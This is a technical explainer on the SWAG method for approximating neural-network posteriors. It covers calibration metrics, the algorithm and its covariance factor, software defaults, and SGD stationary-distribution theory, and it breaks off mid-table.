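# Stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG): a posterior approximation for neural networks, and why its predictive intervals are often too narrow

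## Posteriors, predictive intervals and how calibration is measured

Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging Gaussian (SWAG) in 2019 to estimate how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. Ordinary training produces one network. SWAG fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the weights (learned parameters) that the network passes through late in training, draws many slightly different networks from it, and uses the disagreement among their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Its main appeal is that this takes only one training run. But the drawn networks' predictions sometimes differ much less from one another than from the actual outcomes, so a range meant to contain 95% of outcomes contains far fewer. Assessing this problem requires some terms from Bayesian statistics, where the idea of averaging over networks comes from, and some from weather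 forecasting, where many of the tools for checking a forecast's spread come from.

### From training to a posterior

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write $\theta$ for all of them together. Training looks for weights that make the training data $D$, a set of $N$ inputs $x_i$ with known outcomes $y_i$, probable. The usual search procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of $B$ examples, finds the direction in which a change of weights would most quickly improve the fit to that batch, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. With the two terms that Izmailov (2023), in *Deconstructing Models and Methods in Deep Learning*, includes, one step is

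$$\Delta\theta = \eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta \log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)+\frac{1}{N}\nabla_\theta\log p(\theta)\right).$$

The first term moves the weights towards values that explain the batch. The second comes from the prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over which weights are plausible before seeing any data. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $s^2$, the gradient of its logarithm is $-\theta/s^2$, so the second term shrinks every weight by the same small fraction, $\eta/(Ns^2)$, at every step. Practitioners call this shrinkage weight decay and mostly use it to prevent overfitting. Weight decay corresponds exactly to a Gaussian prior for plain SGD. With momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one, Izmailov describes the implied prior more loosely, as vague and Gaussian-like.

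Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given both:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

SGD with weight decay heads for a peak of this distribution, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) weights, and ignores everything else in it. Bayesian model averaging uses the whole distribution. It predicts with every possible weight setting at once, and weights each one's prediction by its posterior probability:

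$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s\sim p(\theta\mid D).$$

The integral can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. The sum on the right is its Monte Carlo estimate, obtained by drawing $S$ weight settings from the posterior, running the network once with each, and averaging the predicted probabilities (not the weights).

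If the posterior has one sharp peak and predictions barely change across it, the average is nearly the same as the MAP prediction, and the extra work adds little. Izmailov argues that this is rarely true of modern networks, because they have more weights than the data can determine, and many settings that fit the training data equally well give different predictions on new inputs. The Monte Carlo formula assumes draws from the true posterior, but SWAG draws from a Gaussian approximation to it. The estimate can therefore be wrong because $S$ is small or because the Gaussian has the wrong shape or size, and a larger $S$ fixes only the first problem.

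### Two reasons for being unsure

Weight uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty) is the spread in predictions that comes from not knowing the right weights. Observation noise (aleatoric uncertainty) is the spread in outcomes that would remain if the right weights were known. Someone who has taken the bus to work only three times faces both kinds of uncertainty. They don't yet know how long the ride takes on average, which more rides will settle, but even after a thousand rides they won't know whether tomorrow's bus will catch every red light. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that enough data of the right kind can remove weight uncertainty if the model can represent the truth, while no amount of data removes observation noise.

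The boundary between them is partly a matter of choice. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the same variability can fall on either side, depending on the model and its input features. For example, a commuter who starts checking the weather finds that rain explains some of the variation in travel time that had seemed random. For any given model, though, the distinction matters because a range for tomorrow's ride has to allow for both, and the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$ describes only weight uncertainty. Observation noise enters the integral through the other factor, $p(y\mid x,\theta)$.

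### Narrow, wide and about right

A predictive interval is such a range, with a lower end $l_i$ and an upper end $u_i$ for each outcome $y_i$, and a nominal level, such as 80% or 95%, which is the share of outcomes it should contain. Coverage is the share it does contain, over $n$ outcomes:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_i\le y_i\le u_i\},\qquad \text{mean width}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-l_i).$$

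Suppose the commuter times ten rides. Five rides on dry days take 22, 25, 27, 28 and 30 minutes, and five on rainy days take 31, 33, 34, 37 and 43. Before the rides, four forecasters each gave 80% intervals.

| Forecaster | 80% interval (minutes) | Mean width | Rides inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 27.5 to 32.5 | 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Evasive | 0 to 60 | 60 | 10 of 10 |
| Fixed | 24 to 38 | 14 | 8 of 10 |
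| Weather-aware | 24 to 31 if dry, 30 to 38 if rainy | 7.5 | 8 of 10 |

The overconfident forecaster has the narrowest intervals and the worst record. If the rides are independent, a forecaster whose 80% intervals really work would do this badly less than once in a thousand such trials. The evasive one never misses, and tells the commuter nothing. Ranking the four by width alone would put the worst forecast first. Between the last two, width does mean something: both contain eight rides, and the weather-aware forecaster needs little more than half the room. (Ten rides are too few to certify either of them. A perfect 80% forecaster scores exactly eight only about 30% of the time.)

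Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this reasoning into the rule that a forecast should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, so only calibration has to be checked against outcomes. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, follow this rule when they compare SWAG with other methods. They report calibration first, and where coverage differs a lot, they rescale the intervals on held-out data before comparing widths.

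### Checking the whole distribution

Coverage tests a forecast at one level, and an 80% interval can look fine while the 99% interval fails. The probability integral transform (PIT) tests all levels together. If $F_i$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, the PIT value of an outcome is

$$u_i=F_i(y_i),$$

the probability that the forecast gave to anything up to and including what happened. When the forecasts are right and the outcomes continuous, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails, the values pile up near 0 and 1, and their histogram has the shape of a U. Take the overconfident bus forecast as a normal curve centred on 30 minutes, with 27.5 to 32.5 as its central 80%. Three of the ten PIT values then fall below 0.1 and four above 0.9, where a calibrated forecast would average one in each. Forecasts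 that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) adds that biased ones usually give a triangle, so the histogram helps to separate a wrong spread from a wrong centre.

A forecast with a U-shaped PIT histogram is under-dispersed. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) define under-dispersion as a variance of the PIT values above 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. In their worked example, the forecast has the right centre but only three quarters of the right standard deviation, and 10,000 simulated outcomes produce a clear U. With that standard deviation, a nominal 95% interval would contain about 86% of outcomes.

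A single number is handier than a histogram when there are many methods to compare. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, is the average gap between the cumulative distribution $G$ of the PIT values and the uniform one:

$$W_1=\int_0^1 |G(u)-u|\,du\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S+1}\sum_{b=1}^{S+1}\left|\hat G_b-\frac{b}{S+1}\right|.$$

Yadav and colleagues use the version on the right for forecasts that consist of $S$ samples. Each outcome has a rank from 0 to $S$ among its samples, and $\hat G_b$ is the fraction of ranks below $b$. If the samples are calibrated, all $S+1$ ranks are equally likely. The range from the smallest to the largest of 19 samples should then contain 90% of outcomes, since only the lowest and highest of the 20 ranks fall outside it.

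W1 is zero for a calibrated forecast. A forecast with almost no spread, whose errors fall equally often on both sides, has a W1 of 0.25, and only bias can raise it further. The overconfident bus forecast has a W1 of about 0.15. The fixed one, also treated as a normal curve, has a W1 of about 0.035, close to 0.025, the lowest value possible with ten outcomes.

A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a distribution whose centre changed each time. A forecaster who knew the current centre and one who always issued the long-run distribution both produced flat histograms, although the second forecaster's intervals were about 41% wider. A third forecaster was wrong every time, either too high, too low or too spread out, but the errors cancelled and the histogram still looked flat. A low W1 therefore shows that a method's intervals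 are not too narrow on average, but they may still be too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others.

### Scores that mix accuracy with calibration

Much of the literature on SWAG reports neither coverage nor PIT but a score. The commonest is the negative log-likelihood (NLL),

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D),$$

which is low when the model gave high probability to what happened. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each outcome contributes $(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a term that grows with $\log\sigma$. Overconfidence is therefore expensive. The 43-minute ride adds about 22 to the overconfident forecaster's sum through the squared term, against 2.4 for the fixed forecaster.

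The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is gentler with extreme misses, and has the same units as the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term is the typical distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. For a forecast with no spread at all, the score is just the absolute error.

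CRPS and NLL are both proper scoring rules, so no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. Mucsányi and colleagues note that this does not guarantee calibration when the model cannot represent the true distribution. A good score is therefore poor evidence that intervals are wide enough, because among imperfect forecasts an accurate one with too little spread can beat a calibrated one that is less accurate. In the weather experiment of Yadav and colleagues, SWAG and MultiSWAG, a mixture of several SWAG Gaussians, had low (good) CRPS values because their predictions were accurate, although their samples were close to identical. Their credit for spread was only about 5 to 6, against 103 for Stochastic Attention, the paper's own method, which randomises a network's internal attention weights. When the researchers tuned Stochastic Attention for CRPS, the score improved from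 153.64 to 135.43, but W1 rose from 0.040 to 0.093.

For classifiers, which choose among labels, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. ECE is easy to interpret, but a model can easily get a low ECE without useful confidence estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues show that a classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every image has an ECE of zero, though its confidence can't be used to tell correct predictions from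 wrong ones. ECE also changes with the number of bins.

ECE measures calibration for classifiers and interval coverage measures it for regression models, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. Even a single classifier can represent observation noise because it outputs a probability for every label, whereas the usual regression network outputs only one number and cannot. Many of the results that gave SWAG its reputation for good calibration, including the image-recognition tests in Izmailov's thesis, are for classifiers.

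### SWAG among its rivals

SWAG is one of several approximations that take less computation than the exact posterior, and the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg compares them. The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the MAP weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often a Gaussian that treats all weights as independent, and adjusts it during training to resemble the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network at prediction time, so that repeated passes give different answers. Deep ensembles train several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points and average their predictions, which takes several times as much computation as a single network. The survey rates SWAG's calibration as medium, level with variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, and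 that of deep ensembles as high. These ratings are qualitative and rest mostly on classification benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about the coverage of regression intervals. Deep ensembles rate higher because networks trained from different starting points end up in separate low-loss regions of weight space, and their predictions differ in ways that those of nearby networks do not. SWAG draws all its networks from the one region where a single training run ended up.

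## How SWAG builds a Gaussian from the training trajectory

After a network has finished training, SWAG keeps running ordinary SGD at a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving, and records the weights along the way. It then centres a Gaussian on the average of the recorded weights and uses their scatter to determine the covariance. SWAG doesn't change the network's architecture or loss function, so it can start from a network that someone else has already trained.

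### The average of the path

The Gaussian's mean comes from an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues proposed in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) as a way to make networks more accurate. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging an optimiser's steps back to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990.

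In conventional training the learning rate falls towards zero at the end, so the weights settle down. SWA holds it at a fairly high constant value, or lowers it in repeated cycles. With a constant rate, it saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot, at the end of every epoch (one full pass through the training data). The SWA solution is the plain average of $T$ snapshots:

$$\theta_{\text{SWA}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i .$$

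The average can be far more accurate than any of the snapshots in it. Izmailov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.05. The individual snapshots were about 65% accurate. The average of the snapshots from epoch 140 onwards was 81.7% accurate, slightly better than the 80.8% that the same kind of network reached with conventional training.

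They explain this geometrically, treating the snapshots as draws from a Gaussian centred on the best weights. In $d$ dimensions, nearly all such draws lie about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in millions of weights add up to a large distance. The snapshots would therefore lie near the edge of the region of good weights, while their average would lie near the middle.

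Averaging weights also gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the predictions of the snapshots, provided that the snapshots are close together. To first order, a snapshot's prediction is

$$f(\theta_i)\approx f(\theta_{\text{SWA}})+\nabla f(\theta_{\text{SWA}})^{\top}(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{SWA}}).$$

The deviations $\theta_i-\theta_{\text{SWA}}$ sum to zero, so the second term vanishes from the average but not from the individual predictions. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with snapshots from 20 epochs of a cyclical schedule. Consecutive snapshots gave the same label to at most 87.33% of test images, while the weight-averaged network agreed with the averaged predictions on 95.26%. SWA therefore approximates the snapshots' averaged predictions with a single network but discards their disagreement, which is needed to estimate weight uncertainty.

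### Recording the spread

In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) kept the SWA procedure and also recorded additional statistics about the weights. In their algorithm below, squares are taken separately for each weight.

1. Start from the trained weights $\theta_0$. Set the running mean $\bar\theta$ to $\theta_0$ and the running mean of squares $\overline{\theta^2}$ to $\theta_0^2$.
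2. Run SGD at a constant learning rate until the next snapshot is due, usually after one epoch. Call the new weights $\theta_n$.
3. Update both running means:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\frac{n\bar\theta+\theta_n}{n+1},\qquad \overline{\theta^2}\leftarrow\frac{n\overline{\theta^2}+\theta_n^2}{n+1}.$$

4. Store the deviation of the snapshot from the updated mean, $D_n=\theta_n-\bar\theta_n$. If there are now more than $K$ deviations in store, delete the oldest.
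5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $T$ snapshots. The last running mean is $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$.

(The algorithm counts the starting weights $\theta_0$ in the mean and the formula for SWA above does not. With a hundred snapshots the difference is negligible.)

The running means yield a variance for each weight, by the identity that a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

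$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\text{diag}\big(\overline{\theta^2}-\theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\big).$$

This matrix has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, so it describes weights that vary independently of each other. The stored deviations supply the correlations. With the last $K$ of them as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$,

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\hat D\hat D^{\top}.$$

This matrix is called low-rank because it has variance in at most $K$ directions of weight space, however many weights there are. SWAG adds the two matrices and halves the result:

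$$q(\theta)=\mathcal N\Big(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac12\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big)\Big).$$

The learning rate strongly affects the Gaussian's width. If it is too small, the snapshots barely differ and the Gaussian shrinks towards a point, as *UQ-ARMED* (2022) warns in an application to clustered data. How to set the learning rate so that the Gaussian matches the posterior is a separate theoretical question.

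Step 4 uses the running mean because the final mean isn't known until the run is over. This does little harm if the weights fluctuate around a fixed centre, but it matters if they are still drifting. If the weights move in a straight line by the same amount every epoch for 140 epochs, the running mean lags behind by half the distance travelled. With $K=20$, the low-rank matrix then has about 2.7 times the ordinary sample variance along the line. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) defines the low-rank matrix differently, taking deviations from the mean of the last $K$ snapshots only. In the same example, its variance is about 130 times smaller than the original version's. Both versions are called SWAG, but they can produce very different Gaussians if the weights haven't settled.

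### Drawing networks

A Gaussian over $d$ weights normally requires a covariance matrix with $d^2$ entries. SWAG never builds that matrix, because two sets of random numbers are enough to draw from the sum:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2.$$

The entries of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The vector $z_1$ has one entry per weight and perturbs each weight independently. The vector $z_2$ has only $K$ entries, which mix the stored deviations and so move all the weights together, in combinations that SGD produced. Because the two vectors are independent, the covariances of the terms they produce add up to the covariance in the formula for $q(\theta)$. Drawing one set of weights takes computation proportional to $Kd$, which is little compared with training.

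Each draw is a complete network, and averaging the predictions of many draws gives SWAG's estimate of the Bayesian model average. Snapshot ensembles, another method in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, also use weights saved along one training run, but they keep the saved networks, while SWAG keeps a summary from which it can draw any number of new ones.

Batch normalisation causes a problem for networks drawn from the Gaussian. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean of the signals that pass through it and divides by their standard deviation. During training it computes these statistics from the current batch, and it also keeps a running record of them to use on test inputs. That record fits the weights that SGD visited. A drawn network has new weights that have never processed any data, so its signals have different means and standard deviations, and the old record would rescale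 them wrongly. The mismatch can grow from layer to layer. SWA has the same problem, and Izmailov and colleagues solve it by recomputing the statistics in one extra pass over the training data, without changing the weights.

SWAG needs a pass over the training data for every draw to recompute the batch normalisation statistics, so thirty draws require thirty passes before the first prediction. Maddox and colleagues tried skipping this step on two independently trained image classifiers, and the NLL was significantly worse. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they reduced the computation by using a random 10% of the training images to recompute the statistics. Networks that use layer normalisation don't need the extra pass, because it computes its statistics separately for each input.

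### Settings and memory

Maddox and colleagues used $K=20$ and 30 draws in their image-classification experiments. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they trained for 300 epochs and collected one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160, for a total of 140. An example command in the code published by Maddox, Garipov and colleagues lowers the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 for the collection phase. This is consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' advice to choose a value between the largest and smallest rates of the conventional schedule. On ImageNet the collection phase lasted only 10 epochs, with four snapshots per epoch. For language models Maddox and colleagues used $K=10$ and updated the mean after every batch because this greatly improved the results.

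Later users have mostly stayed close to these values. *Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* (2026), for example, applies SWAG to an already trained network, using 40 epochs of SGD, one snapshot per epoch and 30 draws.

The evidence for the defaults comes from tests of accuracy and NLL. A 56-layer image classifier reached the accuracy of the SWA solution with $K=20$ deviations as well as with $K=140$. In the test of the number of draws, about three were enough to match the NLL of SWA, and about 30 gave a stable accuracy. These tests did not measure how widely the predictions of the drawn networks spread, so they don't show that 20 deviations are enough for a predictive interval.

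SWAG stores the mean, the mean of squares and $K$ deviation vectors, each with one number per weight. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) gives the total as $K+2$ numbers per weight. With $K=20$, a network of 10 million weights needs 220 million numbers, or 0.88 gigabytes at four bytes each. A full covariance matrix would need $10^{14}$ numbers, about 400 terabytes. The stored vectors can stay in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor.

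Storing twenty-two copies still takes much more memory than some newer methods need. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports a classification comparison in which SWAG stored 208.37 million numbers and the paper's own low-rank posterior stored 1.47 million. SWAG's accuracy was competitive, but its NLL was worse than the low-rank posterior's.

### SWAG-Diagonal

SWAG-Diagonal is a simpler method that omits the low-rank matrix and uses the Gaussian $\mathcal N(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\Sigma_{\text{diag}})$, without the factor ½. It requires storing only the two running means. In an earlier workshop paper, *Fast Uncertainty Estimates and Bayesian Model Averaging of DNNs*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues treated the diagonal and low-rank matrices as separate methods, each with its own Gaussian. They noted that the low-rank Gaussian is degenerate, meaning that it has no variance outside the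 few directions in $\hat D$. Adding the diagonal matrix fixes this by giving each weight that moved its own variance.

The diagonal matrix has the opposite weakness. For a 164-layer image classifier, Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG-Diagonal had almost no variance in the directions where SWAG's variance is largest. The reason is that if a million weights move together, their combined movement can be large even though each weight moves only a little. SWAG-Diagonal varies each weight independently by that small amount, so the changes mostly cancel along the common direction.

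SWAG-Diagonal does surprisingly well all the same. The table gives the NLL on CIFAR-100, where lower is better, averaged over three runs.

| Network | SWA | SWAG-Diagonal | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.278 | 1.016 | 0.948 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.737 | 0.684 | 0.660 |
| WideResNet-28x10 | 0.668 | 0.615 | 0.608 |

The diagonal matrix alone gives 69% to 88% of SWAG's improvement in NLL over SWA. The results for expected calibration error are less consistent. SWAG has a lower error than SWAG-Diagonal on two of these networks, but on PreResNet-164 its error is 0.059, against 0.024 for SWAG-Diagonal. So a good NLL for SWAG doesn't show that its variance along the main directions of the path is right, because SWAG-Diagonal has hardly any variance there and scores nearly as well.

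### An example with two weights

SWAG can be computed by hand for a network with two weights. Let the trained weights be $\theta_0=(1.0,\,2.0)$, let SGD produce three snapshots, and let $K=3$.

| Step | Weights | Running mean | Running mean of squares | Stored deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.000, 4.000) | none |
| 1 | (1.2, 1.8) | (1.1, 1.9) | (1.220, 3.620) | (0.1, −0.1) |
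| 2 | (0.8, 2.2) | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.027, 4.027) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| 3 | (1.4, 1.6) | (1.1, 1.9) | (1.260, 3.660) | (0.3, −0.3) |

The SWA mean is $(1.1,\,1.9)$. The diagonal variances are $1.26-1.1^2=0.05$ and $3.66-1.9^2=0.05$. The squared deviations of either weight sum to $0.01+0.04+0.09=0.14$, and dividing by $K-1=2$ gives 0.07, so the combined covariance is

$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0\\0&0.05\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.07&-0.07\\-0.07&0.07\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0.06&-0.035\\-0.035&0.06\end{pmatrix}.$$

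Suppose the random numbers for one draw are $z_1=(1,\,-0.5)$ and $z_2=(0.5,\,-1,\,0.2)$. The diagonal term then shifts the mean weights by $(0.158,\,-0.079)$ and the low-rank term shifts them by $(0.155,\,-0.155)$, so the drawn network has weights $(1.413,\,1.666)$.

The two weights add up to 3 in all four recorded positions, so the path is a straight line. The weights drawn from the Gaussian add up to 3.079, so they lie slightly off that line, and only the diagonal term can move them off it.

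### What the factor ½ does

Maddox and colleagues say they use the factor of 1/2 because both matrices contain the variance of each weight, so adding them would count it twice. *UQ-ARMED* describes the result as the mean of two covariance estimates. Averaging works well for the variance of a single weight, since both matrices estimate it. But it also halves the estimated covariance between any two weights, because the diagonal matrix always has a zero in that entry.

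The effect is clearest in two directions in the example. One is along the path, where one weight rises as the other falls. The other is perpendicular to the path, where both weights rise together; SGD never moved in that direction. The table compares SWAG with the ordinary sample covariance of the four positions, which uses deviations from the final mean.

| Covariance | Each weight | Along the path | Unvisited direction |
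|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample covariance | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Diagonal only (SWAG-Diagonal) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Low-rank only | 0.070 | 0.140 | 0 |
| SWAG, with the factor ½ | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| Sum without the factor ½ | 0.120 | 0.190 | 0.050 |

SWAG reduces each weight's variance only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.060. Along the path, it reduces the variance from 0.133 to 0.095, and it adds a variance of 0.025 in a direction where the sample has none.

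With more weights the reduction gets larger. Let $C$ be the sample covariance of the snapshots, and ignore the small differences that come from running means and divisors. SWAG's covariance is then $\frac12(C+\text{diag}\,C)$, and its variance in the direction of a unit vector $v$ is

$$\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Cv+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}v_i^2\,C_{ii}.$$

The first term is half the sample variance in that direction. The second is half of a weighted average of the variances of individual weights. Now suppose that all the movement is along one direction $u$, with variance $\lambda$, so that $C=\lambda uu^{\top}$. SWAG's variance along $u$ is

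$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i^4\Big),$$

and if all $d$ weights share equally in the movement, the sum equals $1/d$. Two weights keep 75% of the variance along the path. (The example comes out slightly lower, at 71%, because of the details just ignored.) A thousand weights keep 50.05%, and a million keep essentially half. The standard deviation falls to about 71% of its sample value, and so does the spread of any prediction that depends only on movement along $u$.

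The variances of the individual weights are unchanged, so the total variance is still $\lambda$, but half of it is now spread over all the directions that SGD didn't visit, with $\lambda/2d$ in each. Whether this makes predictions less varied depends on which directions they are sensitive to. Maddox and colleagues cite Gur-Ari and colleagues, who argue that the path of SGD lies in the directions where predictions change fastest. If so, the factor ½ removes variance from the directions where it would widen the predictions most. But the good scores of SWAG-Diagonal suggest that many tiny variances in other directions also noticeably affect the predictions.

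These results are derived from the formula, not measured on a real network, and they assume that the low-rank matrix reproduces the sample covariance. If a run is still drifting, the inflation from the running mean can outweigh the halving. In the straight-line case above, the two effects together give about 1.35 times the sample variance.

Changing the ½ to another number can't make both variances match the sample variance. Without the factor, SWAG's variance along a single dominant direction in a large network would be almost exactly the sample variance, but its variance for every individual weight would be twice the sample variance. Maddox and colleagues tried several other values on a CIFAR-100 classifier and report that ½ gave the best NLL.

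Software packages handle the covariance's factor of one half differently. lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.swag* builds it into both random terms. In TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.swag*, the `scale` setting multiplies the whole sum and defaults to 1.0. This default is correct for SWAG-Diagonal, but it gives full SWAG twice the covariance in the paper, so reproducing the published method requires setting `scale` to 0.5.

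The default minimum variance can also change the spread. Both packages set one because subtracting the squared running mean from the running mean of squares is prone to rounding error. For example, a weight near 1 that varies by 0.0001 has a variance of $10^{-8}$, which is smaller than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, so the computed variance may be zero or negative. The minimum in lightning-uq-box is $10^{-30}$, which is practically zero. In TorchUncertainty it is $10^{-6}$, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.001, and weights that varied less than this along the training path get the minimum as their diagonal variance.

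Both packages also divide the low-rank matrix by $K-1$ even when the run has produced fewer than $K$ snapshots. If a user sets $K=20$ but stops after five snapshots, the packages divide by 19 instead of 4, which makes the low-rank variance almost five times too small.

The spacing of snapshots also differs. The lightning-uq-box tutorial *Stochastic Weight Averaging* adds SWAG to a small trained regression network with 20 epochs of SGD, $K=30$ and 50 draws, but takes a snapshot at every gradient step. The 30 stored deviations therefore come from consecutive steps and tend to point in similar directions, so the low-rank matrix describes less of the region than it would with 30 snapshots from separate epochs.

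## Whether the spread of SGD weights matches the posterior

The width of SWAG's Gaussian depends on the learning rate and batch size, but the posterior does not, so the two can match only at particular settings. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out these settings in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, and Maddox and colleagues cite their theory as a motivation for SWAG.

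### The case of one weight

At a constant learning rate, SGD never settles at a minimum of the loss. The average gradient pulls the weights towards the minimum, but each batch's gradient differs a little from the average and pushes them away. These two effects eventually balance, and the weights keep moving around the minimum with a fixed spread. Their long-run distribution is called the stationary distribution of SGD.

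Mandt and colleagues assume that, in this phase, the gradient noise is Gaussian with the same covariance throughout the region, the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction. Under these assumptions, the weights follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a restoring pull, and its stationary distribution is Gaussian.

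With a single weight the variance takes only a few lines to derive. Let $L$ be the average loss per training example, meaning the negative log posterior divided by $N$, and put its minimum at zero, so that $L(\theta)=\tfrac12A\theta^2$ plus a constant. $A$ is the curvature. Let $C$ be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next (no longer the covariance of the snapshots, as in the previous section). The gradient of a batch of $B$ examples then has noise $\varepsilon_t$ with variance $C/B$, and one step of SGD is

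$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta A)\,\theta_t-\eta\,\varepsilon_t .$$

In the stationary state, the variance $V$ is the same before and after a step:

$$V=(1-\eta A)^2V+\frac{\eta^2C}{B}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=\frac{\eta C}{BA(2-\eta A)}\approx\frac{\eta C}{2BA}.$$

The approximation is good when $\eta A$ is well below 1. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) proves an equivalent of the exact formula, which holds only when $\eta A<2$. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weight diverges.

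The posterior is proportional to $e^{-NL(\theta)}=e^{-NA\theta^2/2}$, so its variance is $1/(NA)$. Dividing one variance by the other gives

$$\frac{V_{\text{SGD}}}{V_{\text{posterior}}}=\frac{\eta NC}{2B},$$

and the two are equal only if $\eta=2B/(NC)$. The curvature has cancelled. What decides whether SGD spreads too widely or too narrowly is the gradient noise.

### One learning rate for every direction

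With many weights, $A$ becomes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $C$ becomes the covariance matrix of the gradient noise. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors. If $C$ has the same eigenvectors, the one-weight result holds along each of them separately. A single learning rate can then match the posterior along every eigenvector only if the noise has the same variance along all of them.

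Maddox and colleagues illustrate this favourable case with the loss $(x+y)^2+0.05(x-y)^2$, whose curvature is 4 along one diagonal and 0.2 along the other. When they added equally strong noise in both directions, SGD settled into a Gaussian of the correct shape, with twenty times more variance along the flat diagonal.

In real training, the noise differs greatly between directions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes it as strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest. A common idealisation sets the noise covariance equal to the curvature, $C=A$. The SGD variance is then $\eta/(2B)$ in every direction, because the stronger noise in a sharp direction is cancelled by a stronger pull towards the minimum. The posterior, however, is wide in flat directions and narrow in sharp ones.

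Take a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 128 and 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR training sets.

| Curvature $A$ | Posterior variance | SGD variance | SGD compared with posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002 | 0.000039 | 195 times too large |
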